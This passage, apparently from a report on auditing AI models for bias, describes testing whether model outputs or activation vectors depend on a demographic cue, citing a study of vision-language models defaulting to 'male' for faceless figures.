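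The two approaches can be combined for outputs longer than one word. Van Koevering and Field compared responses on nine measures chosen in advance, including length, readability and formality. An auditor could instead convert the responses to vectors with a separate, open model and test whether those vectors depend on the cue. This would work for closed models and could detect differences that the nine measures miss. The auditor would still have to read the responses to find out what the differences were and whom they disadvantaged.

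Activations matter most when someone uses them directly. *Vision-Language Models Suppress Female Representations Under Ambiguous Input* (2026) examined models that describe images. When forced to choose a gender for faceless figures at work, the models tended to answer "male", even for occupations stereotyped as female, and their internal gender associations did not match these answers. Image search, content ranking and hiring tools increasingly take activation vectors as input without using the model's text. A paired test of the text would not cover those systems, but an HSIC test could examine the vectors they receive.
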